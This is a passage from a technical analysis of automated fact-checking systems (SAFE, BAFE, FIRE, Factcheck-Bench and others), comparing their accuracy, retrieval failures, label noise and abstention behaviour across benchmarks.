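of the claims. If SAFE is wrong on a share $s$ of the claims, independently of the annotators, the two agree on $(1-q)(1-s) + qs$ of them. Setting this to 72%, and SAFE's share of correct verdicts among the disagreements to 76%, gives $q \approx 23\%$ and $s \approx 9\%$. The published figures fix $q$, but they don't determine how it divides between $\delta$ and $h$.

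| Wikipedia label differs from the truth ($\delta$) | Annotators' mistakes ($h$) | Expected agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 64% |
| 10% | 17% | 72% |
| 20% | 6% | about 90% |

The last column allows a check because Min and colleagues had two annotators label each item in a tenth of their data. The annotators agreed on 96% of the claims for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. These rates fit the bottom row and rule out the top one, at least if annotators err independently.

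They probably don't. In the bottom row, a fifth of all claims would be true but missing from Wikipedia, while the annotators marked only about 27% of claims as unsupported. Nearly three quarters of those unsupported claims would have to be true, which is unlikely for language models from 2022 and early 2023. It's more likely that two annotators often overlooked the same passage. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI and found cases of both kinds. Seven were labeled unsupported because Wikipedia didn't mention them. One of these was that the silent-film actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 *Cleopatra*, which is on neither her page nor the film's. Three others were annotation errors, including a claim about a Romanian newspaper's staff that was on the newspaper's Wikipedia page instead of the journalist's.

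So a good part of the 28% disagreement, though probably not most of it, comes from using two different definitions of correctness. The 76% is also based on a sample of only 100, which gives it a margin of error of about eight points either way.

BTW Media's *Google's DeepMind unveils a superhuman AI system SAFE* reported a different objection from the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who said "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. "Underpaid" is debatable, since Min and colleagues hired freelancers at 15 to 25 dollars an hour, but those freelancers were not professional fact-checkers. A fair comparison would give expert fact-checkers the same question and web access as SAFE.

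### Annotators with access to the whole web

Zhao and colleagues came closer to this. They split 18 biographies written by three language models into 786 claims, and three trained university students judged every claim with full access to the internet. All three agreed on 685 claims, and a majority vote decided the rest. Against these labels, SAFE was right on 84.5% of the claims. Its 15.5% error rate is well above the 9% that the original study's figures imply. The rates may differ partly because the two studies used different claims and models, but the original study also re-examined only disagreements, so it would have missed any claim that SAFE and the annotators both got wrong.

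The automatic version of FActScore, which compares each claim with a single Wikipedia page, agreed with the students on only 70.0% of the claims. It rejected the claim "The Devil's Advocate was directed by Taylor Hackford" in a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, because the director's name is on the film's page but not on Flaherty's.

Zhao and colleagues' own checker, BAFE, combines the two sources. It first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page, as FActScore does, and accepts the claim if the page supports it. Otherwise, a language model rewrites the claim to stand alone, issues one Google query, and reads the titles and snippets of the top five results. BAFE also removes the misleading "Missing:" notes. It agreed with the students on 89.3% of the claims, cost a seventh as much as SAFE, and took a quarter of the time.

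BAFE got 152 more of the 786 verdicts right than FActScore did. If BAFE's first level gives the same verdicts as FActScore, its second level must have changed at least 152 of them (19%), all from unsupported to supported. The verdicts on those claims in the biographies would then depend on whether the checker used one encyclopedia page or the web.

BAFE searches Google only when Wikipedia doesn't appear to support a claim, so if Wikipedia appears to support a false claim, BAFE accepts it without checking further. The agreement rate can obscure this problem, because a lenient checker makes few errors when most claims are true. By BAFE's measurements, more than 90% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies are supported, and a program that accepted every claim would score about as well on them as BAFE does on the whole test. Without separate results for true and false claims, one can't tell how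 much of BAFE's lead over SAFE comes from finding better evidence and how much from accepting more claims.

### True and false claims scored separately

Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, do give separate results. They collected 94 ChatGPT answers chosen as likely to contain mistakes, including some hallucinations that users had posted on Twitter. Ten annotators, from master's students to professors, worked in pairs. An automatic search supplied five pieces of evidence for each claim, and the annotators searched by hand if these didn't settle it. Of the 661 claims worth checking, they judged 472 true and 159 false, and left 30 undecided. These labels record whether a claim is true. LLM-AggreFact's Factcheck-GPT component comes from the same project.

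More than half of the automatically retrieved evidence was irrelevant. The annotators had to search by hand for 26% of the true claims (125) and 48% of the false ones (76), so the automatic search failed at almost twice the rate on false claims, which a fact-checker is meant to catch. Wang and colleagues suggest that a query built on a false premise tends to miss the evidence against it. There may be no page saying, for instance, that a person did not win a prize.

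The table shows how checkers did on this dataset. The first five rows come from Wang and colleagues and the last three from Xie and colleagues. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two recall columns.

| Checker | Recall, true claims | Recall, false claims | F1, true | F1, false | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 0% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.33 | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 with Wikipedia | 67% | 60% | 0.76 | 0.41 | 64% |
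| GPT-3.5 with web search | 74% | 62% | 0.81 | 0.46 | 68% |
| Perplexity.ai | 73% | 76% | 0.83 | 0.53 | 75% |
| Factcheck-GPT (GPT-4 with web search) | 71% | 80% | 0.79 | 0.63 | 76% |
| FIRE with GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 74% | 0.87 | 0.67 | 79% |
| FIRE with o1-preview | 86% | 75% | 0.88 | 0.69 | 81% |
| FIRE with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79% | 85% | 0.86 | 0.69 | 82% |

Every real checker has a much lower F1 on false claims than on true ones, and Wang and colleagues conclude that false claims are harder to identify. The recall figures don't support this, since Perplexity.ai, Factcheck-GPT and FIRE with Claude 3.5 Sonnet all recognise a larger share of the false claims than of the true ones. Their F1 on false claims is low because true claims are much more common, so wrongly flagging even a modest share of them greatly lowers precision.

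The same effect seems to have inflated Factcheck-GPT's lead over Perplexity.ai. The precision and recall that Wang and colleagues report imply that about 19% of the claims were false for Perplexity.ai and about 28% for Factcheck-GPT. Apparently the team either tested the two systems on different sets of claims or handled undecided claims differently. If 19% of the claims had been false for Factcheck-GPT too, its F1 on false claims would have been 0.53, the same as Perplexity.ai's. The two systems' balanced accuracy differs by one point.

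FIRE's results look better, but Xie and colleagues used Factcheck-Bench as their development set, so they chose FIRE's settings using the same claims that are in the table. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The expensive models did only slightly better than the cheap ones. Running o1-preview on the dataset cost $146, compared with 19 cents for GPT-4o-mini, and their scores differed by about two points.

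If only 5% of claims were false, as in the earlier example of a modern model's answers, four out of five flags from FIRE with GPT-4o-mini would be wrong.

*Factcheck-Bench* also labels the intermediate steps, such as whether each piece of evidence supports the claim. Models from 2023 did badly on that task, with ChatGPT scoring an F1 of around 0.1 at recognising evidence that refutes a claim. Many comparisons don't score the intermediate steps. *OpenFactCheck* (2024), for example, pools Factcheck-Bench with three other datasets and scores only the final verdict, so its results don't show whether a checker failed to find the evidence or misread it.

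### Datasets that barely need a search

Xie and colleagues compared FIRE with SAFE on three further datasets. They also ran FIRE without its search tool, as a claim-only baseline. The table gives balanced accuracy, calculated from their recall figures. Every system used GPT-4o.

| System | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK | BingCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 83% | 70% | 75% |
| FIRE | 80% | 70% | 78% |
| FIRE without search | 71% | 71% | 78% |

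Searching adds about nine points on FacTool-QA but nothing on the other two datasets, because their claims are mostly common knowledge that GPT-4o had already learned. The datasets are also small. BingCheck has 42 false claims in this version, so three of them are enough to produce the gap between SAFE and FIRE.

FIRE with GPT-4o-mini gave 135 wrong verdicts on the 559 claims in these datasets, and Xie and colleagues examined all of them by hand.

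| Cause | Claims |
|---|---|
| Not a claim at all, such as a bare name | 13 |
| Unclear, ambiguous or subjective claim | 20 |
| The dataset's label was probably wrong | 11 |
| Expert knowledge needed | 4 |
| The model remembered something false | 16 |
| The retrieved evidence was missing, incomplete or wrong | 30 |
| Faulty or overly strict reasoning | 26 |
| The facts themselves are in dispute | 15 |

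The dataset was at fault in 44 of the 135 cases, and another 15 had no settled answer. One claim labelled false said that choosing local, organic food in season can reduce emissions from long-distance transport, but this claim seems right. FELM-WK was the worst of the three datasets, with bad claims or labels causing half of its 66 apparent failures.

Eleven wrong labels among 559 claims is only 2%, well below the 6.7% that Seo and colleagues found in supplied-document benchmarks. But Xie and colleagues checked only the claims on which FIRE and the label disagreed, so they would have missed any wrong label that FIRE agreed with. Correcting the 11 labels would raise FIRE's accuracy from 76% to 78%, so most of its errors would remain. Xie and colleagues didn't check the labels of Factcheck-Bench in this way.

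The 16 false memories result from letting the model answer without searching, but requiring at least one search on every claim didn't help. When Xie and colleagues tried this on Factcheck-Bench, the cost of searching nearly doubled, recall on false claims rose from 74% to 78%, and recall on true claims fell from 84% to 81%.

### OpenAI's graders for GPT-5

Developers use web checkers of this kind to report how often their own models are wrong. For GPT-5, OpenAI relied on the grader whose verdicts human raters shared on 75% of claims. On real ChatGPT traffic with browsing switched on, OpenAI reports these results:

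| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The 25% disagreement is hard to reconcile with error rates this low. If the grader and the humans each sort claims into correct and incorrect, they can disagree only on claims that at least one of them calls incorrect. Even for GPT-4o, the grader flags just 12.9% of claims. To reach 25%, the humans would have to flag another 12%, almost all different from the claims the grader flagged. Yet OpenAI found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. Probably the validation sample contained far more errors than ordinary traffic, or the raters had more than two options. Either way, the 75% agreement rate can't provide a margin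 of error for the 4.5%.

The grader flags 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims, so it can't be wrongly flagging more than 4.5% of them. The flag rate doesn't limit how many errors the grader misses, and the missed errors may be the hardest to find on the web. The comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute rates if the grader misses about the same share of each model's errors. But if a better model's remaining errors are more obscure, the grader could miss a larger share of them, which would exaggerate the improvement.

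OpenAI used o3 to grade its tests on public prompts, including o3's own answers. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 in these tests. If o3 misses more errors in its own answers than in gpt-5-thinking's, the true gap is larger. The section of the system card that describes this grader doesn't compare its grades with human labels.

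## Replacing supplied evidence with retrieved evidence

A checker that has to search finds sufficient evidence for some claims and not for others. Call the share of claims with sufficient evidence $s$. If the verifier is right on a share $a_1$ of those claims and on a share $a_0$ of the rest, then

$$\text{accuracy} = s\,a_1 + (1-s)\,a_0$$

A supplied-document test estimates only $a_1$, and does so under cleaner conditions than those on the web. When the search finds too little evidence, a verifier can be right only by recalling the answer, inferring it from hints, or guessing.

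In an invented example, checker A has $a_1 = 0.90$ and $a_0 = 0.30$, and checker B has $a_1 = 0.84$ and $a_0 = 0.60$.

| Share of claims with sufficient evidence | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 5/6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 1/5 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

A supplied-document test would rank A first, but B is the better checker unless the search succeeds for more than five claims in six.

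*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of passages sufficient for a question if a reader could give a plausible, definite answer from them, even if that answer is false. The newspaper article with the wrong cost for the Lindmoor tunnel is sufficient in this sense, so misleading sources also lower $a_1$.

Joren and colleagues measured both accuracies on 115 difficult questions, after people had judged whether the passages for each were sufficient. On the 63 questions with sufficient passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 54 right and GPT-4o got 52. On the other 52 questions, Claude got 5 right and GPT-4o got 12. GPT-4o therefore got more right overall, 64 to 59, although Claude did better when the passages were sufficient. This is the same pattern as A and B, but with so few questions the reversal may be luck, and these were 2024 models answering questions instead of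 checking claims.

Even hand-picked evidence leaves $s$ below 1. FreshQA, one of the datasets Joren and colleagues used, comes with web pages chosen to support each answer, but a language model judged those pages sufficient for only 77.4% of the questions.

### Nine systems on four datasets

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares nine systems on AVeriTeC, SciFact and two climate datasets, ClimateFEVER and ClimateCheck. ClimateFEVER pairs climate claims with Wikipedia sentences, while ClimateCheck pairs social-media posts with scientific abstracts, which a checker must find in a collection of 394,269.

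Five of the systems receive no evidence. One picks verdicts at random, two apply logistic regression to the words of the claim, and two are small language models trained on each dataset. The team ran two general models, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, both with and without retrieved evidence. The last two systems, AIC CTU and Sanctuary, came first and second in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition and have their own search components. The table shows a selection of macro-F1 scores in percent.

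| System | Evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | None | 23.3 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 21.8 |
| Logistic regression (TF-IDF) | None | 37.1 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 36.8 |
| Longformer, trained | None | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 29.2 |
| Llama 70B | None | 43.4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 70B | Retrieved | 43.2 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| Sanctuary | Retrieved | 48.2 | 70.0 | 31.4 | 38.9 |
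| AIC CTU | Retrieved | 37.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 33.6 |

Sanctuary leads on three datasets and scores below random guessing on the fourth. The ranking also depends on the measure. On AVeriTeC, Sanctuary is more accurate than AIC CTU (70.9% to 60.6%), but AIC CTU does better on the competition's own score (0.54 to 0.22), which also accounts for evidence quality.

However, the ClimateCheck column looks unreliable. Usmanova and colleagues also give an F1 score for each label, and Sanctuary's three scores on ClimateCheck average 51%, not the 31% in the column. Llama 70B's scores with retrieved evidence average 50%, which would put it above the same model without evidence. On the other three datasets, these averages match the reported overall scores to within about a point for every system that uses evidence. The Llama models' accuracy figures also suggest that the ClimateCheck runs with and without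 evidence covered different numbers of claims. The paper's most striking result, that evidence made verdicts much worse on ClimateCheck, may therefore come from a mistake in the tables.

The team then gave the two Llama models gold evidence to measure how much the search had contributed to their errors. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, at each step.

| Model and change | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
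|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, from no evidence to retrieved | +21.6 | +0.3 | −24.4 | +3.9 |
| Llama 8B, from retrieved to gold | +16 | +19 | +14 | +20 |
| Llama 70B, from no evidence to retrieved | +6.8 | +0.3 | −19.4 | +20.1 |
| Llama 70B, from retrieved to gold | +14 | +18 | +15 | +22 |

Replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence adds 14 to 22 points in every case, and Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. But they measured this for only two of the nine systems, both from the same model family. On ClimateCheck, retrieved evidence lowers scores by more than switching to gold evidence restores, so on the published figures both models do worse with gold evidence than with none, which poor retrieval can't explain.

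The retrieval was poor. TF-IDF, the method that gold evidence replaced, ranks documents by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight. Its top five results contained 12.6% of the gold evidence on AVeriTeC, 21.7% on SciFact, 8.0% on ClimateCheck and 13.8% on ClimateFEVER. Using the top 20 results raised the figure to 81% on SciFact but left it at 12.6% on AVeriTeC. Usmanova and colleagues say this is because most AVeriTeC claims have a single gold document. But even with one gold document per claim, a longer list should include some of the documents that missed the top five, so something other than the ranking may have kept them out.

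### Claude Opus 4.8 with three kinds of evidence

Usmanova and colleagues also kept the verifier and prompt fixed and changed only the evidence. Their verifier was Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than either Llama. They tested it on 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck. In a further run, they let the model search again, as FIRE does. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals calculated from the number of correct verdicts.

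| Evidence | AVeriTeC accuracy | ClimateCheck accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% (70–89) | 69.1% (56–80) |
| Retrieved once with TF-IDF | 38.1% (27–50) | 60.0% (47–72) |
| FIRE-style agent | 47.6% (36–60) | 56.4% (43–69) |
| Gold | 87.3% (77–93) | 70.9% (58–81) |

On AVeriTeC, retrieved passages lowered accuracy by far too much for chance to explain. The other differences are much less certain. There were four more correct verdicts with gold evidence than with no evidence on AVeriTeC, and one more on ClimateCheck, where all four results are consistent with the same underlying accuracy.

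Usmanova and colleagues conclude from the 49-point gap between retrieved and gold evidence that retrieval is the bottleneck even for a frontier model. But Llama 70B scored 70.8% on AVeriTeC with passages from BM25, a method similar to TF-IDF that found slightly less of the gold evidence. Llama is a weaker model than Opus and its evidence was no better, yet it scored almost twice as high, so poor evidence can't be the only reason for Opus's 38.1%.

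The accuracy formula gives a rough idea of what happened. If 12.6% of the claims had sufficient evidence and Opus was right on 87% of those, it must have been right on about 31% of the others:

$$\frac{0.381 - 0.126 \times 0.873}{1 - 0.126} \approx 0.31$$

With no passages, the verifier was right on 81% of the whole sample. So a verifier's $a_0$ isn't fixed, since it can be high when the verifier is given no passages and drop sharply when it is given useless ones.

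The instructions may account for much of this. The prompts that Usmanova and colleagues print for the Llama models define "not enough information" as evidence that is insufficient to decide. A model that gets three irrelevant passages and follows such an instruction will choose that label even if it could judge the claim correctly without them, and the choice will nearly always count as an error on AVeriTeC. It would matter a great deal to a newsroom whether a wrong verdict was an abstention or a false accusation or approval, but the published results don't divide Opus's 39 wrong verdicts by label.

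The FIRE-style agent could request a second search, which returned eight passages instead of three, but it did so on only 16 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims. It got 33 claims wrong, so it gave at least 17 wrong verdicts without a second search. Better ranking alone would not prevent a model from ending its search too early.

### What a high claim-only score means

A verifier can do well without evidence by using knowledge of the world or by exploiting regularities in the dataset, such as words that appear mostly in false claims. Logistic regression on the words of a claim has no world knowledge, so any score above chance comes from those regularities. The TF-IDF version beat random verdicts by 26.7 points of macro-F1 on ClimateCheck, 15.0 on ClimateFEVER, 13.7 on AVeriTeC and 6.5 on SciFact. ClimateCheck labels are evidently easy to guess from phrasing or topic.

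Opus was not specifically trained on these datasets' labels, so its 81.0% on AVeriTeC is more likely to come from memory. Its macro-F1 of 69.0% shows that it did not answer "refuted" every time. It may have drawn on general knowledge about the world. Its training data may also have included the fact-checks themselves, which journalists published in 2023 or earlier and which have been online since.

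If memorized fact-checks explain the claim-only score, the comparison understates the value of searching. A model can't have memorized a fact-check of a claim about last week's events, so its claim-only score on such claims would fall towards chance, and even mediocre evidence might then help.

For AVeriTeC's gold condition, Usmanova and colleagues joined the annotators' questions and answers into one text. The answers are short and address the claim directly. The annotators produced them while working through a finished fact-check, so some may state its conclusion. The retrieved condition used passages from ordinary web pages. The 49 points therefore include the benefit of having a person read and digest the evidence first.

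*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tried to reduce this kind of leak. It used professional fact-checks as gold evidence, but first had GPT-4o-mini delete every sentence that stated or strongly implied the verdict. The remaining text was still written by someone who had already reached a conclusion and chosen the facts to fit it.

Label noise makes small differences in these results unreliable. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models re-examine 40 errors, and both models judged 38% of them to be annotation mistakes or debatable cases. The team therefore treats gaps of less than about five points as noise. That threshold is approximate because the two models agreed on only 72% of the cases.

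### Why irrelevant passages can be worse than none

Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, though GPT-4o's barely changed (34.4% to 31.2%). Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of context makes a model more confident. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave wrong answers to 40% of the hand-labelled questions with insufficient passages, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 37%.

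This is the reverse of what the instructions may have done to Opus, but both effects lower accuracy. A checker asked about the Lindmoor tunnel might retrieve three pages about other tunnels. If it knows the true cost, the pages may lead it to treat the question as open. If it doesn't, a figure for another tunnel may lead it to answer when it should have declined. Which effect occurs will depend on the prompt, the model, and how closely the useless passages resemble useful ones.

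On three standard question sets, though, the stronger models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient passages. Many of those answers probably came from memory. In other cases the passage supplied one missing step or cleared up an ambiguous question, and some questions had only two possible answers. A verifier also picks from only three or four labels, so $a_0$ partly reflects guessing and depends on how many labels the test uses.

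### Results with better searches

Stronger searches help on AVeriTeC, the dataset where Opus lost 43 points with TF-IDF passages. *ClaimCheck* is a checker built on Qwen3-4B, a model with only 4 billion parameters. It writes its own Google queries, keeps to pages published before the claim, summarises each page, and discards the unhelpful ones. Qwen3-4B scored 52.0% without evidence and 76.4% inside this checker. GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 74.6% with OpenAI's web search, although that search could return the fact-checks themselves.

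*ClaimCheck* has no gold condition, so how much perfect evidence would improve its accuracy is unknown. Its other results give mixed support to the theory that evidence is the bottleneck. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 76.0% on a sample of 100 claims, no better than the small version, as one would expect if evidence were the limit. But how well the model reads its evidence evidently matters too, because on another run of 100 claims, accuracy fell from 75% to 66% when the developers switched off its step-by-step reasoning while it summarised pages, and to 65% when they switched it off for the final verdict.

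In *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, Saqlain (2026) ran a cleaner experiment, testing two small Gemini models on 100 SciFact claims with live searches of PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. The models checked the claims under four conditions: with no evidence, with one search using the claim's words, with up to four searches using queries the model wrote, and with the gold abstracts. The table gives their accuracy in each condition.

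| Model | No evidence | One search | Own queries | Gold abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 53% | 62% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 59% | 49% | 62% | 79% |

The single search found a gold abstract for 6% of the claims that had one, and the models' own queries found one for about 20%. The differences among the first three columns could be due to chance, but those between the last two could not. Like Usmanova and colleagues, Saqlain concludes that retrieval is the main bottleneck.

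With the single search, the models lost accuracy by abstaining too often. Without evidence, they answered "not enough information" for 4% and 9% of the claims. After one bad search, they did so for 59% and 70%, although only 36% of the claims carry that label. These abstentions replaced confident errors and some correct verdicts.

Saqlain's recall figures make it possible to split the verdicts by type of claim, and the split weakens his conclusion considerably.

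| Correct verdicts | On 64 supported or contradicted claims | On 36 "not enough information" claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1, own queries | 50 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1, gold abstracts | 58 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.5, own queries | 47 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.5, gold abstracts | 48 | 31 |

On the claims that evidence can settle, Gemini 3.5 did almost as well with its own searches as with the gold abstracts, although it had found a gold abstract for only a fifth of these claims. Other papers, or its memory, were usually enough. So the share of gold documents a search finds can be far below $s$. Most of the gap for both models comes from the claims labelled "not enough information". In SciFact that label means that particular abstracts don't settle the claim. A search of all of PubMed may find a paper that does, and a checker that reads it and gives a verdict is marked wrong. Saqlain notes that some errors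 may reflect newer or different evidence. If many of them do, better retrieval would raise scores by much less than the 17 to 24 points between the last two columns.

### PubMed for claims about public health

Whether retrieval helps also depends on whether the collection contains the kind of evidence a claim needs. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) tested biomedical and health claims from five datasets, with 1,752 in the test set. These are the average macro-F1 scores of nine trained classifiers and three general language models, all of which gave only a verdict.

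| Verifiers | Claim alone | PubMed evidence | Gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifiers | 0.547 | 0.386 | 0.692 |
| General language models | 0.331 | 0.343 | 0.648 |

For the three classifiers that Deka and Singh examined more closely, retrieved abstracts spoiled a correct verdict about twice as often as they rescued a wrong one. To measure how much of the benefit of gold evidence retrieval recovers, they compare the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label with the claim alone ($p_C$), with retrieved evidence ($p_R$), and with gold evidence ($p_G$):

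$$\text{recovery} = \frac{p_R - p_C}{p_G - p_C}$$

They limit this value to between −1 and 1 for each claim, then average it over the claims for which gold evidence helps. A score of 1 means that retrieved evidence helped as much as gold evidence, and a negative score means that it did harm. The average was 0.68 on PubMedQA, whose questions come from research abstracts, 0.44 on SciFact, and −0.38 on PUBHEALTH, which covers health news and rumours. An abstract about vaccine chemistry, even from a reputable journal, doesn't help to check a rumour about what a health minister said.

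Deka and Singh therefore suggest searching only when it is likely to help. In a simulation, they used PubMed evidence for the datasets where recovery was positive and the claim alone for the rest. This raised the classifiers' macro-F1 only from 0.547 to 0.567, even though they had used the test results to choose the datasets. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims and searches only for the groups about which the model is unsure, which takes about 80% fewer searches than VeriFastScore. As with FIRE, the risk is that the model will be sure of something false.

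### When one supplied document is not enough

Gold evidence gave the best result in all these experiments, but a checker that searches can be more accurate than one given evidence chosen by experts. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* Their labels are based on what is listed as established in expert-run databases, such as whether one protein activates another. On 406 molecular biology claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the label 60.3% of the time when it read one reference abstract chosen by experts, and 52.2% of the time when it read five abstracts from a simple search. Ai and colleagues' agent, which searches in rounds and keeps a running record of the facts it finds, matched about 78% of the time.

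With both the single abstract and the simple search, the model called too many claims refuted because it treated a lack of support as evidence against the claim. Opus may have made the opposite error by abstaining, but in either case the verifier had to choose a verdict when evidence was missing. Distinguishing these failures from search failures requires a record of what each part of the checker received and passed on, like the one Pavlíček and colleagues kept for their checker.

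Checking claims against the single abstract worked poorly because one paper can't show whether a field accepts a claim. A later study may have overturned the paper's finding, or the curators may have weighed several papers that disagree. Even a verifier that reads its abstract perfectly will get some labels wrong, and a checker that searches well can outperform it.

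## Tracing an error from the evidence store to the verdict

Pavlíček and colleagues saved everything that passed between the parts of their checker, so they could follow the gold evidence through each stage:

$$\text{store} \rightarrow \text{candidates} \rightarrow \text{packet} \rightarrow \text{verifier's verdict} \rightarrow \text{final verdict}$$

In its simplest form, the checker searches once, with the claim as the query. The search combines word matching with a comparison of meaning and returns up to 40 candidate passages. A second model ranks these, and at most eight go into the packet, which is all the verifier reads. The verifier returns a verdict and marks whether each passage supports or refutes the claim. A program then checks this reply against validation rules and replaces any verdict that breaks one with "not enough information".

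FEVER's annotators could record several alternative sets of sentences, each enough to decide the claim. The evidence for claim $i$ is complete at a given stage if at least one whole set is there:

$$C_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A \subseteq P_i \text{ for some } A \in \mathcal{A}_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathcal{A}_i$ holds the alternative sets and $P_i$ is the gold evidence present at that stage.

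The team used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 100 from AVeriTeC, and 93 from FEVER 2.0, a set of claims people wrote to be hard for fact-checkers. A single 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.5, did all the reading and writing. It checked every claim against a small evidence store and a full one. The small stores contained only annotated evidence: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and, for each AVeriTeC claim, the annotators' questions and answers. The full stores were a Wikipedia snapshot of 20.8 million passages and AVeriTeC's archived web pages, with about 550,000 passages per claim.

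### Errors with the evidence in hand

Almost any search succeeds with the small stores. Of the 228 claims with gold evidence, 226 had complete evidence in the packet, but the checker got 62 of the 228 wrong. Of these 62 errors, 56 were wrong verdicts on complete evidence, four were technical failures such as a badly formatted reply, and two were cases where the packet lacked part of the evidence.

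The most common mistake was answering "not enough information" for a claim labelled supported or refuted. This happened 33 times with complete evidence. The verifier itself abstained in 15 of these cases. In the other 18, it gave a different verdict, which a validation rule overturned.

One of the 18 was a FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the gold sentence, which describes the holiday as honouring exactly those contributions. The verifier reasoned correctly that this refuted the claim and marked the passage as refuting it, but then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The program requires at least one passage that agrees with the verdict. It found none, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

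The same contradiction occurred in four other cases, and taking the verdict from the marked passages would have given the right label in all five. Switching off the rules would not have helped in these cases, because the verdict field was wrong too. Across all 293 claims, the rules removed ten correct verdicts and produced five correct ones. The net loss was on AVeriTeC, where the rules cut correct verdicts from 71 to 65.

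Most of that damage came from a rule for claims about what somebody said. Certain words trigger an extra check of who said what and when. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states", about Nigeria, triggered it because the program mistook "states" for a verb. The rule overturned ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. The fault is specific to one program, but without the saved verdicts it would have looked like excessive caution in the verifier.

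The verifier's own 15 abstentions are less clearly errors. In one case, the evidence described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film. The annotators took this to refute the claim that it is a horror film, but the verifier abstained because a film can be both. That is close to the reasoning in FEVER's guidelines, under which "Colombian" does not refute "Canadian". In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fake news site. The annotators counted this as a refutation, but the verifier abstained on the grounds that the passages did not address the event itself. These descriptions come from an analysis by the language model Claude that no independent human annotators validated.

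Dataset designers disagree about this boundary too. In *FEVEROUS* (2021), a later dataset built on Wikipedia, annotators label a claim refuted if it would mislead them given the evidence, which reverses FEVER's label for the Shakira example. Usmanova and colleagues found that about 30% of the ClimateFEVER errors they sampled involved confusion between "refuted" and "not enough information".

In a separate test, Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical packets. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 85% on FEVER, from 60% to 80% on FEVER 2.0, and from 48% to 72% on AVeriTeC, and no model was best on all three. On the 215 claims labelled supported or refuted, the models answered "not enough information" between 17 and 82 times each. The 9-billion-parameter model had the lowest count, 17, and a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters had 28. Some of these abstentions may have been justified, because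 the team used an earlier prompt for this test and did not trace the gold evidence in the packets.

### What a full store does to "not enough information"

With the full stores, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.0% on FEVER, from 74.2% to 57.0% on FEVER 2.0, and from 65.0% to 36.0% on AVeriTeC. The table shows the number of correct verdicts by label.

| Claims | Small stores | Full stores |
|---|---|---|
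| FEVER, supported or refuted (66) | 57 | 56 |
| FEVER, not enough information (34) | 24 | 6 |
| FEVER 2.0, supported or refuted (62) | 44 | 45 |
| FEVER 2.0, not enough information (31) | 25 | 8 |
| AVeriTeC, supported (21) | 17 | 14 |
| AVeriTeC, refuted (66) | 42 | 20 |
| AVeriTeC, not enough or conflicting evidence (13) | 6 | 2 |

On the two Wikipedia datasets, the checker did as well as before on claims that Wikipedia can settle, even though only 109 of the 128 had complete evidence in the packet, down from 127. Other passages, partial evidence or the model's memory must often have been enough. Almost all the loss was on claims labelled "not enough information". With the full store, the checker got 51 of these 65 claims wrong, answering "supported" or "refuted" in 48 cases.

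The small stores had made these claims unusually easy. For 39 of the 65, the store contained nothing on the subject, and the checker correctly abstained on 38. The other 26 were variants of claims that did have gold evidence, so the store held related passages, and the checker got only 11 right. The move to the full store lost 35 correct verdicts. At most 11 of those could have come from the 26 variants, so at least 24 came from claims for which the small store had nothing on the subject.

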